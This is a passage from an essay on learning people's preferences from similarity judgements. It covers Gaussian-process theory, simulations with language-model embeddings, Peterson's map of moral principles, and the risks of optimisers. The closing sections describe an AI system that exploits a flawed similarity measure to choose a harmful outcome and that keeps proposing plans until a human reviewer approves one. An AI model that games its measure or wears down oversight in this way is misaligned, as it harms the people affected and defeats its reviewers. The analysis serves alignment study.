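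Their theory imagines a teacher and a student who both predict values with a Gaussian process but use different similarities. Errors can occur among the judged cases, or between a judged case and a new one. Suppose a new case has the same similarity *c* to two judged cases with utilities *y*₁ and *y*₂, and the judged cases have a similarity *p* to each other. The prediction is then

prediction = *c*(*y*₁ + *y*₂) ÷ (1 + *p*)

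If the student's value of *c* is wrong by *e*, the prediction is wrong by *e*(*y*₁ + *y*₂) ÷ (1 + *p*). If *p* is wrong by *e* instead, the prediction is wrong by that amount multiplied by *c* ÷ (1 + *p*′), where *p*′ is the student's incorrect value. For similarities between 0 and 1, this factor is at most 1. With *c* = 0.6, *p* = 0.2 and both utilities equal to 1, the correct prediction is 1. Lowering *c* by 0.1 reduces it to 0.83, while raising *p* by 0.1 reduces it only to 0.92.

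The conclusion also holds for the hospital patient, whose case doesn't fit the assumption of equal similarities. Her prediction was (0.8 − 0.3) ÷ (1 − 0.2) = 0.625. Lowering the similarity between unconsciousness and recovery by 0.1 changes it by 0.125, while the same reduction in the similarity between recovery and death changes it by only 0.07. More importantly, as long as the similarity between recovery and death stays below 1, no error in it could reverse the prediction's sign, as swapping the other two similarities did. But if two judged cases are nearly identical and have opposite utilities, the formula divides by a number close to zero, and a small error in their similarity can matter more.

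Wynn and colleagues also relate alignment to the size of the errors. If the similarities in both measures have a standard deviation of σ and correlate at ρ, the gap between the two measures has a standard deviation of

σ√(2(1 − ρ))

The gap is 0.45σ at a correlation of 0.9, σ at 0.5 and 1.41σ at zero. Much of the gap therefore comes from the first small drop in correlation below 1.

### Simulations with a perfect measure

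To test the theory, Wynn and colleagues ran more than 2,300 simulations with three types of learner. Each simulation had 50 actions with moral scores between −3 and 3. The learner repeatedly chose an action, received a noisy version of its score and used a table of similarities to estimate the other actions' scores. To lower the alignment, the researchers replaced some actions' scores with random numbers and rebuilt the table from the altered scores.

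Learners with better-aligned tables had higher average scores (correlations of 0.65 to 0.75, depending on the type of learner) and took fewer immoral actions (correlations of −0.70 to −0.80). Below a certain level of alignment, the learners did worse than a standard algorithm that ignores similarity and learns about each action separately.

The perfect similarity table in these simulations was circular because it came from the moral scores themselves. The simulations show how quickly performance falls when such a measure is corrupted, but they are not evidence that people's similarity judgements would work.

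### People's judgements of fifty actions

The human study is better evidence because the similarity judgements were separate from the value ratings. Wynn and colleagues wrote 50 short descriptions of actions, such as refusing to pay a taxi driver or stealing a quarter from a shopkeeper. Two hundred people rated the similarity of pairs of actions from 0 to 100, with more than 20 ratings for each of the 1,225 pairs. Another 200 people rated the actions on ten values, including morality, fairness and loyalty, with 20 people assigned to each value.

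In the main experiment, the learners used similarity tables from 20 language models instead of using the human similarities directly. Sixteen were embedding models, and four were GPT models that rated how related two actions were. The researchers checked whether the models that agreed more with people produced better learners. GPT-4 had the highest agreement, at 0.40, and the lowest-scoring models were at 0.06.

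Each learner had 1,000 steps to learn from 25 of the actions, and then had to choose among the other 25 without further feedback. The table gives the correlation between a model's alignment and the average reward on these unseen actions. The last two columns use alignment measured only on the pairs named in the heading.

| Value | All pairs | Pairs of judged actions | Judged–unseen pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
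| Morality | 0.63 | 0.50 | 0.77 |
| Integrity | 0.61 | 0.53 | 0.77 |
| Loyalty | 0.60 | 0.45 | 0.75 |
| Social status | 0.55 | 0.42 | 0.73 |
| Compassion | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.69 |
| Popularity | 0.45 | 0.40 | 0.62 |
| Honesty | 0.41 | 0.35 | 0.60 |
| Fairness | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.57 |
| Enjoyability | 0.23 | 0.27 | 0.50 |
| Difficulty | −0.24 | −0.48 | −0.06 |

As the theory predicts, agreement with people about how the unseen actions relate to the judged ones mattered most. A correlation across models can't prove that alignment caused the better results, since better-aligned models may also be better in other ways. Wynn and colleagues therefore gradually mixed the human similarities into each embedding model's table, and the learners improved on every measure.

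The evidence that alignment makes learning safer is more mixed. For morality, compassion, integrity and loyalty, learners with better-aligned tables took slightly more bad actions (those rated below 50) while they were learning. They took more actions rated just under 50 but far fewer rated near zero.

The main exception was difficulty, where alignment had no significant benefit on unseen actions. The researchers suspect that this is because difficulty depends on each person's abilities. A similarity table averaged over many people may not suit a judgement that varies so much between them.

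### The control with text length

Wynn and colleagues also ran a control in which the reward was the description's length in characters. They built a second similarity table for it from the differences in length. The numbers below are average rewards out of 100, with the number of bad actions in brackets.

| Similarity | Reward | While learning | Unseen actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | Morality | 80 (38) | 71 (18) |
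| Length | Morality | 44 (594) | 52 (438) |
| Human | Text length | 70 (72) | 48 (476) |
| Length | Text length | 80 (31) | 44 (531) |

The human similarities were far better for learning morality, and the length similarities were better for learning about length. On unseen actions, though, the length similarities did no better than the human ones, even when length was the reward. Their performance depended heavily on how the actions were split into halves, and in further runs they usually matched or beat the human similarities. Even a measure built from the reward itself can fail if the judged cases are a poor sample.

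The control also complicates the explanation for difficulty, because with difficulty as the reward, the human table scored 66 on unseen actions and the length table only 43. Human similarities therefore seem to carry some information about difficulty, although the language models that agreed more with them did no better.

Raters were not told in what respect to compare the actions, so their similarity ratings may already reflect their values, as Tversky's work suggested such ratings can.

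Nine language models also did the task without a similarity table, choosing actions based on the descriptions and earlier rewards. Most averaged less than one immoral action, and the worst averaged about three. An explicit measure was therefore of little use here to a model that can already predict what people consider moral. A harder test would need outcomes for which the model can't predict this.

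### Later evidence

Larger studies, mostly with pictures, have since confirmed that human similarity judgements can improve a model's ability to generalise. In *Aligning machine and human visual representations across abstraction levels*, Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2025) trained a model to imitate human choices of the odd one out among three images. They then used that model to label many more sets of three images, and retrained other image models on the results. One model had placed lizards near plants with similar colours and textures, but after retraining it placed them near other animals. Retraining also improved accuracy in 32 of 40 tests where the models had only one labelled example of each category. This supports the idea that a human-like similarity measure lets a system learn more from a single judgement, although the judgements here were about what an image shows, not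 whether anyone wants it.

People in the same study often disagreed. When the three images came from broadly different categories, people agreed with each other only 62% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. The retrained models matched the majority answer in 66% to 69% of cases. Matching the majority is a reasonable aim for a shared measure, but the majority may disagree with the person whose preferences the system is meant to predict.

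Word comparisons show a similar gap. *Cat, Rat, Meow* (2025) found that even small language models often choose the same word as most people, but that their embedding distances poorly capture where people disagree. According to *Aligned Machine* (2026), agreement between embedding models and people also varies with the model and whether the items are texts, images or both. A good alignment score on one kind of item is therefore weak evidence of good alignment on another.

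A single score can also hide why a model agrees with people. *Dimensions underlying the representational alignment of deep neural networks with humans* (Mahner, Muttenthaler and colleagues, 2025) compared 4.7 million human odd-one-out choices with those of an image-recognition network. People relied mainly on meaning, such as whether something is food, while the network relied more on appearance, such as whether it is round. Four other networks showed the same bias. A model used to extrapolate preferences can therefore have the familiar problem of relying on surface similarity, even if it agrees with people on most triplets.

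Most of these methods learn one fixed measure, but people's judgments of similarity also depend on context. *Context Sensitivity Improves Human-Machine Visual Alignment* (Born, Neuhäuser et al., 2026) studied how people had picked the odd one out of three images with a fourth image in view. Among a dog, a canoe and a horse-drawn cart, the dog was the odd one out under a fixed measure, since the other two are vehicles. With a picture of a deer in view, people picked the canoe. A model that reweighted its features according to the context image predicted such choices up to 15% more accurately than a fixed one.

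This fits Goodman's point that a pilot and a passenger would compare luggage differently. If a designer asks people which outcomes are alike without giving a purpose, the resulting measure may not suit any of the decisions it is for. Asking which outcomes are alike "in ways that matter to you" would help, but the answers would then depend more on the preferences the system is trying to learn.

Findings on moral content are mixed. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that language models' internal representations separate moral concepts in much the same way as people do. But *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (2026) did not detect a standard division in moral psychology between concerns about individuals and concerns that bind groups together. These results may be compatible, because a model can distinguish care from loyalty without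 grouping all moral concerns the way psychologists do. The division is also a theory about people, so a model that departs from it is not necessarily mistaken.

*Value Entanglement* (2026) found that in an OpenAI embedding model, the direction that represents moral goodness correlated at 0.58 with the direction for good grammar. A similarity measure based on these embeddings might therefore place a well-written description of a bad outcome too close to good outcomes.

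Using several models may not remove such errors, because models can closely match one another and still share the same mistakes. Liu and colleagues studied how training on one value affects others, and compared the similarities between values inside four models after two kinds of training. These similarities correlated with one another at 0.84 on average, but even the best similarities correlated at only 0.45 with the actual effects of training.

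### Outcomes that people do not understand

Bobu and colleagues intend similarity queries for robots that people know from everyday life. Unfamiliar outcomes are harder to compare, because people can only judge similarity by what they perceive or know. Suppose a designer shows someone three short films: a patient who is recovering, a patient who is permanently unconscious and a person who has died. Some patients without awareness have their eyes open, so a viewer who knows nothing about the condition might say the two living patients are the most alike. The triplet loss would then move permanent unconsciousness closer to recovery.

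Asking more people would not correct this. Averaging reduces errors that differ from person to person, such as those from different viewpoints, but not an error that everyone makes for the same reason. A slow answer might signal an error, and Bobu and colleagues suggest using response times to decide how much to trust an answer. Muttenthaler and colleagues found that their retrained models tended to be less certain about the triplets that took people longer. But a viewer misled by open eyes may answer quickly and confidently.

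People can usually compare two judged outcomes well, since they understood both well enough to judge them. They are more likely to be wrong about how similar an unfamiliar outcome is to the judged ones. Wynn and colleagues' theory suggests that these mistakes are serious, because those similarities affect the prediction most.

The designer could explain the outcome before asking. Once the viewer knows that the unconscious patient experiences nothing, she can make a sensible comparison, although the explanation has also told her which feature to look at. But she can then also say directly whether she would want to live in that state, so the similarity question saves no effort for that outcome. It is worth asking only if her answer also improves predictions about outcomes that nobody has explained to her, and those predictions depend on whether the embedding generalizes her answer correctly.

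## Mapping moral cases by their similarity

The methods described so far use similarity to judged cases to predict a number, such as a rating or a reward, for new ones. The philosopher Martin Peterson uses similarity to work out which moral principle applies to a new case. He presented the method in his 2017 book *The Ethics of Technology*. In 2019 he proposed it for autonomous systems, because engineers could implement it without first specifying a utility function.

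Peterson (2017) uses "case" to mean a situation in which someone has to make a choice, such as whether to launch a space shuttle, rather than an outcome. Ethicists who study such cases often appeal to several principles, such as autonomy and fairness, and weigh them against each other when they conflict. In *Moralens geometri* (Swedish for "the geometry of morality"), Peterson objects that it is usually unclear how this weighing works. He wants to keep the principles but choose between them using Aristotle's advice to treat like cases alike.

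### Concepts as regions

The idea comes from the theory of conceptual spaces, in which the philosopher Peter Gärdenfors treats similarity as distance and a concept as a region. Verheyen and Peterson (2020), in *Can we Use Conceptual Spaces to Model Moral Principles?*, explain it with colours. People see light blue and ice blue as more alike than ice blue and mahogany red, so the two blues are closer together in a space with three dimensions (hue, chroma and lightness). The theory also explains how children can learn concepts quickly. A child who knows a few typical birds and fish can tell, without a definition of a bird, that a penguin is one because it is more like a crow than a typical fish.

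Peterson treats moral principles in the same way. Lokhorst (2018), in *Martin Peterson*, a review of the book, quotes the method's four steps, which are roughly:

1. Choose some paradigm cases, in which there is almost no doubt about what to do and why.
2. Name the principle that best explains the judgement in each one.
3. Compare all the cases, including the doubtful ones, for moral similarity.
4. Place the cases on a map and assign every point to the nearest paradigm case. Each new case then falls under that paradigm's principle.

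Mathematicians call the division in the last step a Voronoi tessellation. Peterson uses five principles, each of which gives a condition that a technological intervention must meet to be right:

- Cost-benefit: its benefits exceed its costs by more than those of any alternative.
- Precautionary: people take reasonable measures against threats that are uncertain but not negligible.
- Sustainability: it causes no significant long-term depletion of natural, social or economic resources.
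- Autonomy: it does not reduce the independence, self-governance or freedom of the people it affects.
- Fairness: it does not lead to unfair inequalities among them.

### A small map

Suppose a map has three paradigm cases. The Challenger disaster is at (0, 0) and stands for the precautionary principle. In that case, managers launched a space shuttle despite an engineer's unproven warning about a leak. A choice between safety improvements for cars is at (4, 0) and stands for the cost-benefit principle. Internet censorship in China is at (0, 3) and stands for the autonomy principle. The table gives the straight-line distances from three new cases to each paradigm case.

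| New case | To Challenger | To car safety | To censorship | Principle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 1.4 | 3.2 | 2.2 | Precautionary |
| (3, 1) | 3.2 | 1.4 | 3.6 | Cost-benefit |
| (2, 1.5) | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 | All three |

The border between the precautionary and cost-benefit regions runs halfway between their paradigms, along the line where the first coordinate is 2. The third case is at the point where all three regions meet.

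A principle can also have more than one paradigm. Suppose we add a second precautionary case at (2, −1), and a new case appears at (2.5, 0). The new case is 1.5 from car safety and 2.5 from Challenger, so the cost-benefit principle applies if we use Challenger as the precautionary paradigm. But the new case is only 1.1 from the second precautionary case, so the precautionary principle applies if we use that one instead. Peterson calls such areas moral grey zones and argues that an act there can be both right and wrong to some degree.

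In practice, the coordinates have to come from people's ratings. Peterson had 583 students at Texas A&M University compare ten cases in pairs, with 30 to 52 students rating each pair. An average of 0 meant fully similar and 7 meant no moral similarity. Multidimensional scaling then finds the positions whose distances best match these averages. It always involves some distortion, like drawing a flat map of the earth.

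The distortion here was also unavoidable because the students' ratings break the triangle inequality, as Tversky would have expected. They put case 5 at 0.9 from case 7 and 2.5 from case 8, so any map that preserves those distances can place cases 7 and 8 at most 3.4 apart, but the average rating for that pair was 4.4. Adding dimensions to the map would not help.

In eight of the ten cases, most students had chosen the principle whose region contained the case on the finished map. However, Peterson had placed each paradigm at the average position of the cases to which most students applied its principle, so the method itself produced some of this agreement. He also describes how to avoid this by choosing the paradigms before drawing the map. The Challenger case would be a good candidate, since 89.5% of the students applied the precautionary principle to it.

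### Similar in what respect?

Critics of the book asked what people are rating when they rate moral similarity. The philosopher Kristin Shrader-Frechette, in a 2017 review also titled *The Ethics of Technology*, agrees with Goodman that asking how similar two cases are makes no sense until someone specifies in what respect. For example, the Challenger launch and Chinese censorship are alike in that people in authority overrode someone else, but very different in how much danger they posed to life. If one rater thinks about authority and another about danger, they are rating different things, and averaging their ratings is hard to justify. Lokhorst makes the same objection and lists more than a hundred virtues, from acceptance to zeal, that a rater might have in mind.

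In the book, Peterson defends his method by arguing that people may be unable to compare cases accurately along dimensions chosen in advance. He would have them judge overall similarity instead, and have a researcher interpret the dimensions of the resulting map. Shrader-Frechette replies that if people can't judge similarity in a named respect, there is little reason to trust them in an unnamed one. This reply seems too quick, because people can often recognise that two faces are alike without being able to name the features responsible. But Peterson still needs evidence that different raters have roughly the same thing in mind.

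Another problem is that the case descriptions are only 100 to 200 words long, and Shrader-Frechette argues that what they leave out may determine which principle people choose. The book's greenhouse gas case covers only sustainability. If it had added that poor countries have emitted the least and will suffer the most, raters might have chosen fairness. Verheyen and Peterson also expect that adding the costs of postponing the launch to the Challenger case would move it into a grey zone between the precautionary and cost-benefit principles. For an AI system, this means that whoever describes a new case has a lot of influence over where the system places it on the map.

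Lokhorst also asks why there should be five principles, since four or six would divide the map just as well. The method assigns every new case to one of its principles, even if none of them covers the consideration that matters most in that case.

### A test with 392 students

Verheyen and Peterson designed a new study to answer the objection about respects. They recruited 475 engineering ethics students at Texas A&M and kept the answers of 392, after removing those who failed an attention check, did not understand the instructions or said they had not made enough effort. The study used ten cases, two for each principle. Every student rated the moral similarity of all 45 pairs on a seven-point scale and chose the principle that should apply to each case, with "none of the principles listed here" as an option.

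Students were told to ignore accidental factual, physical or historical similarities, but not which moral features to compare. In Survey A, 173 students chose the principles before rating similarity. The other 219, in Survey B, rated similarity before they saw the principles. Both groups produced similar maps, so reading the principles first had no apparent effect on which cases the students considered alike.

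Verheyen and Peterson measured how well a map fits by its stress, which is roughly the typical error as a share of the typical distance. They compared this with the stress of maps made from random numbers and set a cut-off three standard deviations below the average for the random maps.

| Map | Survey A | Survey B | Random average | Cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two dimensions | 0.155 | 0.167 | 0.235 | 0.174 |
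| Three dimensions | 0.088 | 0.088 | 0.140 | 0.092 |

All four maps fit better than chance, though not by a wide margin. They also passed a second test, which shuffled the students' own averages among the pairs. In three dimensions, the two cases for each principle were close together and the five principles occupied separate regions, but in two dimensions the autonomy and fairness cases were mixed together. Verheyen and Peterson accept that one could read this as a reason for having four principles instead of five.

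The structure was also mostly local. When the researchers kept only one case for each principle, most of the 32 possible maps were no better than maps of shuffled data. A separate sample of 204 students gave a similar result. This test had little power, because a three-dimensional map of five cases has nine adjustable quantities to fit only ten distances. But the full maps also represented small differences between cases better than large ones. The ratings therefore show which cases form close pairs much better than they show how those pairs are arranged. A new case would be easy to classify if it closely resembled a paradigm, but its position would mean little if it resembled none of them.

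Some of the closeness may also come from how the cases were described. The researchers took care to avoid obvious similarities in content between the two cases for each principle. The autonomy cases, for example, concern censorship in China and a Texas law on fracking. But both sustainability cases describe environmental projects. And in the published summary of the fracking case, property owners feel that the law restricts their "independence, self-governance and freedom", the three things the autonomy principle protects. A student could therefore match the case to the principle by its wording.

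### What a reliability of 0.99 shows

The average ratings had a reliability of 0.99 in both surveys. To calculate this, Verheyen and Peterson split the students into two groups, correlated the groups' averages and adjusted the result for the size of the full sample. The high reliability means that another sample of the same size, drawn from similar students, would give almost the same averages. But individual students agreed only weakly, with an average correlation between two students' ratings of 0.29 in Survey A and 0.23 in Survey B.

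These figures are consistent because averaging cancels individual differences. If the average correlation between two raters is *r*, the Spearman–Brown formula gives the reliability of the average of *N* raters:

reliability = *Nr* ÷ (1 + (*N* − 1)*r*)

For Survey A, this is 173 × 0.29 ÷ (1 + 172 × 0.29), or about 0.99. The formula also predicts the other reliabilities in the study:

| Raters averaged | Predicted | Reported |
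|---|---|---|
| Survey A, all 173 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Survey A, half | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| Survey A, 17 | 0.87 | 0.88 |
| Survey B, all 219 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| Survey B, half | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| Survey B, 22 | 0.87 | 0.86 |

The high reliability therefore adds almost no information beyond the two low correlations. Even if the correlation between raters were only 0.05, about 1,900 raters would be enough for a reliability of 0.99.

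High reliability is also compatible with Shrader-Frechette's objection. Suppose half of 200 raters compare cases by their consequences and the other half by their fairness. If two raters from the same group correlate at 0.5 and two from different groups at zero, the average correlation is about 0.25, close to what the study found, and the reliability of the overall average is about 0.985. Any large random sample would contain both groups in similar proportions and give the same stable map, but this map would blend judgments about consequences with judgments about fairness.

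Looking at individuals is a better test. Verheyen and Peterson started from a shared map and stretched or compressed each dimension by a weight to fit each person's ratings. Someone who ignored a dimension completely would have a weight near zero on it. The smallest weight they found was 0.76, which is evidence against completely separate camps, although they did not report what weights random answers would produce. Students who chose unintended principles more often also tended to fit the shared map less well, with correlations of about 0.3.

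The choices of principle show partial agreement too. The intended principle was the most popular choice for all ten cases, and between 46% and 86% of the students chose it in Survey A. Overall agreement was about halfway between chance and perfect agreement, and only 9% of the students classified all ten cases as intended. Professional philosophers may not agree much more. Shea (2019), in another review called *The Ethics of Technology*, points out that in an earlier study for Peterson's book, only 41% of philosophers applied the sustainability principle to a climate case that Peterson treated as a paradigm for it.

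The study therefore refutes the strongest version of the objection by showing that raters have something in common, but they may still be answering partly different questions. That possibility matters a lot for predicting one person's preferences. With correlations of 0.29 and 0.23, a student's ratings would correlate at about 0.5 with the average of everyone else's, so that average would account for only about a quarter of the variation in the student's ratings. Some of the remaining variation is probably carelessness rather than real disagreement, but we can't tell how much because each student rated each pair only once.

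Giving each person a separate map would also be difficult. Among maps built from random samples of 20 students, 30% to 50% failed at least one of the tests of fit, depending on the survey and the number of dimensions. With samples of 80, 1% to 14% failed.

### From principle to verdict

Even a perfect map would only identify the relevant principle, and two cases under the same principle can call for opposite actions. In one of the two cost-benefit cases in Verheyen and Peterson's study, a government with a limited budget must choose among car safety improvements that cost from $0 to $450,000 per year of life saved. Under the cost-benefit principle, it should go ahead with the cheapest. In the other, a government could spend tax money on reducing carbon dioxide emissions. Each ton causes only $21 of damage, and the reductions would be worth their cost only if the damage were at least $36,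 so under the same principle the government should not spend the money.

The students rated these cases as similar, and the cases were close together on the map. A nearest-neighbour method that copied the verdict from the car safety case would therefore wrongly conclude that the money should be spent on emissions. Peterson's method carries over the principle and applies it to the new facts. For emissions, the net benefit is $21 − $36 = −$15 a ton. If the estimate of the damage rose from $21 to $50 a ton, the net benefit would be +$14 and the verdict would change, though most people would probably still consider the two versions of the case morally almost identical.

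This is an advantage over carrying a utility directly, because similarity only has to pick out the kind of consideration that matters. It works well for the cost-benefit principle, since arithmetic can then give the answer. The other principles contain words such as "reasonable", "significant" and "unfair", and Shrader-Frechette argues that people could use them to justify contradictory actions. One of the precautionary cases is about whether it would have been right to ban the solvent trichloroethylene in the 1990s, when studies had shown that it causes cancer in animals but scientists disagreed about humans. Two people can agree that the precautionary principle applies and still disagree about whether a ban was a reasonable precaution. In Survey A, 86% of the students chose that principle, but they were not asked whether they would have supported the ban.

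Shea concludes that the weighing Peterson hoped to avoid comes back in other forms, such as disputes about which paradigm is closest or what a word in a principle means. Verheyen and Peterson partly concede this, admitting that their model does not capture how people balance conflicting principles, since people give similarity ratings after the balancing is done. They also present their results as a description of people's opinions. Using the map to decide what someone ought to do requires the further assumption that people's similarity judgements are reasonably accurate.

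### Separate algorithms for separate kinds of choice

The Oxford philosopher Ruth Chang also wants to sort choices by what matters in them before any system calculates which option is best. The University of Oxford's *Write-up of Ethics in AI Colloquium* summarises a talk in which she argued that AI designers are wrong to use non-evaluative proxies for values across a wide range of circumstances. In most emergencies, for example, a heartbeat is a good proxy for what a hospital patient values, but it is a bad one if she is permanently unconscious. Chang instead proposes "small AI", in which designers build a separate algorithm for each set of choices where the same values matter.

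A hospital might then have one algorithm for decisions about prolonging life, in which awareness, pain and the patient's own wishes all matter, and another for allocating beds, in which fairness between patients matters more. The same feature could have different weights in the two algorithms, or even opposite effects. This would avoid some of the errors of a single similarity measure that treats a feature the same way everywhere. But someone has to decide where one kind of choice ends and another begins. Peterson's method derives those boundaries from people's similarity ratings, while a designer of small AI has to know in advance which values matter in which choices.

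The two proposals also differ in how they handle conflicts between values. Peterson mainly aims to find one principle that settles the case. In a grey zone, a person is "free to randomize among all these acts" as long as they give each principle its due weight, according to a passage from the book quoted by Shrader-Frechette. Chang would allow several values to matter within one kind of choice, and thinks that they sometimes leave two options "on a par". *Human in the Loop!* defines such options as comparable, but neither better than the other nor equally good. The choice between becoming a physician and becoming an architect might be an example. Chang argues that nothing about the options themselves could justify settling such a choice with a coin toss, and that a machine should recognise the choice as hard and involve a person.

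A single utility number can't represent two options that are on a par, for the same reason it couldn't represent Fleisher's two careers. Chang is therefore developing a different model of decisions with support from a UK research grant on AI safety, according to *The Parity Model*, from Oxford's Faculty of Law.

In the hospital patient's case, either approach could show that permanent unconsciousness belongs with other decisions about prolonging life, where survival and awareness both matter. The second patient, who values a living body whether or not she is aware, could fully agree with that classification and still want the opposite treatment.

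## What happens when an optimiser searches far from the judged cases

An AI system that acts on predicted preferences compares the outcomes it could bring about and chooses the one with the highest predicted utility, so it picks the cases itself instead of being given them. In 2012, a reader of Muehlhauser's tutorial on preferences in AI objected that this makes similarity a brittle guide. People judge how well a wish matches what they want by thinking of futures they can imagine, while a powerful optimiser compares every future it could produce. If a future that nobody thought of satisfies the wish slightly better than the rest, the optimiser will choose it, even if people would find it horrible.

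Another reader recalled that in *The X-Files*, Mulder wishes for peace on earth and a genie grants the wish by wiping out the Earth's population. A third reader was less worried, expecting even an imperfect utility function to rank being alive above being dead, so the result would be a slightly worse world, not a catastrophe. Which of them is right depends largely on how the prediction errors are distributed.

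### How choosing the highest estimate selects for errors

Suppose a system compares 1,000 options that all have a true utility of 0. Its estimate for each has an independent, normally distributed error with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, so someone who checked a random sample would find no bias. But the system chooses the option with the highest estimate, which averages about 3.2, all of it error. The average overestimate grows with the number of options, from about 1.5 for ten to 4.9 for a million. Errors for similar outcomes tend to be correlated, though, so choosing among a thousand variants of one plan produces a smaller overestimate than choosing among a thousand unrelated plans.

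Options usually do differ in value. If their true utilities also have a standard deviation of 1, the highest estimate averages 4.6, while the chosen option's true utility averages about 2.3. The system overestimates the option it chooses but still chooses fairly well, since the best option available is worth about 3.2. Halving every estimate would correct the overestimate without changing the choice. A Gaussian process makes this kind of correction automatically if its kernel and noise level are right. There is a good case for being less worried when the errors are like these.

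Now suppose the measure is perfect for 990 of the options but omits something important about the other ten, which gives their estimates an error with a standard deviation of 10. The best of the 990 has an estimate of about 3.2, which is also its true value. The highest estimate among the other ten averages about 15, so the optimiser chooses one of those ten about 99% of the time, and that option is worth only about 0.15 on average. A test on 20 options chosen at random would have an 82% chance of including none of those ten, so the measure would probably look perfect in testing even though it leads to a poor choice almost every time.

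### Outcomes that resemble recovery only on the measure

A distance-based Gaussian process predicts values close to its prior mean for outcomes far from any the person has judged, so an optimiser has little to gain from choosing them. The process gives its highest predictions to outcomes that its distance measure places close to something she values highly, whether or not they share what she values about it.

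For the hospital patient, the predicted utility of any outcome is 1.25 × (similarity to recovery − similarity to death). Suppose that her doctors could treat her successfully but leave her with a limp, which she would hardly mind. The system could instead keep her permanently unconscious while machines exercise her muscles and keep her body in perfect condition. It could also replace her failing organs with artificial ones, which she would be very happy with. The measure that mostly compares bodies might give these figures:

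| Outcome | Similarity to recovery | Similarity to death | Prediction | Standard deviation | Prediction minus standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recovery with a limp | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.88 | 0.44 | 0.44 |
| Unconscious, perfect body | 0.95 | 0.1 | 1.06 | 0.30 | 0.76 |
| Recovery with artificial organs | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.25 | 0.91 | −0.66 |
| Completely unfamiliar outcome | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | −1 |

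The unconscious patient with the perfect body gets the highest prediction, higher even than the 1 for the full recovery that she judged, because on this measure her body would be less like a corpse than an ordinary recovered patient's. A less capable system might never have found this outcome, since nobody would naturally propose it as a treatment.

### What caution costs

A common remedy is to penalise uncertainty, for example by subtracting the standard deviation from each prediction, as in the last column. Full recovery then ranks first again if it is available, because the patient judged it herself and its prediction has no uncertainty. The penalty also lowers the completely unfamiliar outcome to the same level as death. But if full recovery is impossible, the system still chooses the perfect unconscious body, and its lead over recovery with a limp grows from 0.19 to 0.32. This is because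 the penalty is smaller for outcomes that measure close to a judged case, and the unconscious body measures closer to full recovery than the limp does.

The penalty also lowers the scores of outcomes that are good but unfamiliar. The artificial organs would give the patient what she wants, but their score drops from 0.25 to −0.66. A larger penalty makes the system safer against unknown outcomes but even less likely to find improvements that nobody has tried.

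The system could instead ask the patient before acting on an uncertain prediction. If it asks whenever the standard deviation is above 0.4, it will ask about the limp and the artificial organs but not about permanent unconsciousness. Asking about every plan before carrying it out would be safer, but it would take much more of people's time, and the optimiser may then find plans that exploit their mistakes. Suppose a reviewer has an independent 1% chance of wrongly approving each bad plan, and the system keeps proposing new ones until one is approved. The chance that the reviewer approves one of the first 100 is 63%.

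Reviewers also have to understand the plans. Armstrong points out that a list of the future positions of atoms could be perfectly accurate and mean nothing to us. The system therefore has to summarise, which requires judging what matters. In a summary based on the faulty measure, the patient might read that her heart will be strong and her muscles in excellent condition. It even becomes hard to tell whether an answer is uncoerced. We would want an AI to say "do this or your child dies" if that were true and there were no time to explain, but we wouldn't want it to have caused the emergency or let it develop.

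One of the tutorial's readers suggested giving a low rank to everything the person can't imagine, and accepted that this would rule out many possible futures. Some of those futures would be very good. A person in the Middle Ages who applied the rule might have excluded most of modern medicine. The rule also doesn't protect against bad outcomes that are easy to imagine once someone mentions them, such as an empty planet or an unconscious patient.

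None of these remedies detects a confident error in the similarity measure. The prediction's standard deviation comes from the same measure, so an error that makes a bad outcome seem close to recovery also makes the prediction seem reliable. A ban on outcomes people can't imagine doesn't apply to one that seems familiar. Reviewers can catch the error, but only if they know the patient in that outcome would never regain awareness.

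A second similarity measure would help more. If it mostly compared awareness, it might swap the two similarities and predict −1.06 where the first measure predicts +1.06. Such a large disagreement is a good reason to ask for a human judgement. The designer would then need a way to devise the second measure.

### Finding the features that come apart

Model splintering is Armstrong's term for what happens when the concepts behind a goal break down. In his interview with AXRP, he described changes ranging from a car being painted a new colour, where the concept of a car obviously still applies, to a completely new account of what the world consists of. *Concept Extrapolation*, a collection of his posts, gives the extreme example of defining human beings in terms of quantum fields.

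In Armstrong's formal version, a world model is a set of features with a probability distribution over their values. One model of a gas uses pressure, temperature and volume, related by the ideal gas law. A more detailed model describes atoms bouncing around. If all the atoms are of one type, the old law carries over as a statistical summary of the new model. If there are several types, the two models may conflict, and someone has to work out how far the old features still apply. A goal stated in terms of the old features has the same problem.

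An old concept can have more than one successor. Physicists now define temperature through the relationship between energy and entropy, but how hot a day feels is also a successor to the everyday idea. Someone who asks for a warm house probably cares about the feeling. Other extensions go against what people originally meant. Armstrong gives the example of the statement that "all men are created equal", which he connects fairly directly to votes for women. He regards this as a successful extrapolation, although an accurate model of how the signatories would have voted would probably have predicted that they would oppose it.

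To extend a goal, a system first has to find candidate goals that could replace it. Armstrong described a toy AI that gets its reward from pictures of faces, in which every smiling face has "happy" written on it and every other face has "sad". Once the AI can change the text, it can produce an unsmiling face labelled "happy". Armstrong proposes that the AI then generate one candidate goal based on the expression and another based on the text.

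The number of candidates depends on what else the system has seen. In another of his examples, a program learns to label pictures of two stacked digits, either both zeros or both ones. People see two features, the top digit and the bottom digit, but every curve in either digit would also work, so there are hundreds of possible features. Unlabelled pictures with a zero above a one show that the two digits can vary separately. If the program instead saw pictures that mixed the left half of one digit with the right half of another, different features would matter.

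Armstrong's company, Aligned AI, tested the idea in CoinRun, a simple platform game that rewards an agent for reaching a coin. During training the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, so "get the coin" and "go right" fitted the rewards equally well. When the researchers moved the coin to random places, a standard agent usually ran past it and did only slightly better than a program that just moved and jumped to the right. Aligned AI's algorithm explored the new levels without rewards and found both goals. An agent that pursued both had twice the standard agent's lead over the simple program. Another agent, which asked a person one question by showing a picture of success under each goal, had more than four times the standard agent's lead.

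This is encouraging because one answer corrected the error in every level, and one answer would also be enough in the hospital patient's case. But in CoinRun the system could visit levels where the two features did not occur together, and anyone can understand a picture of a coin. In a future that nobody has experienced, the system would have to predict which features might stop occurring together, and people might find the resulting question much harder to answer.

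### Preferences about distant situations

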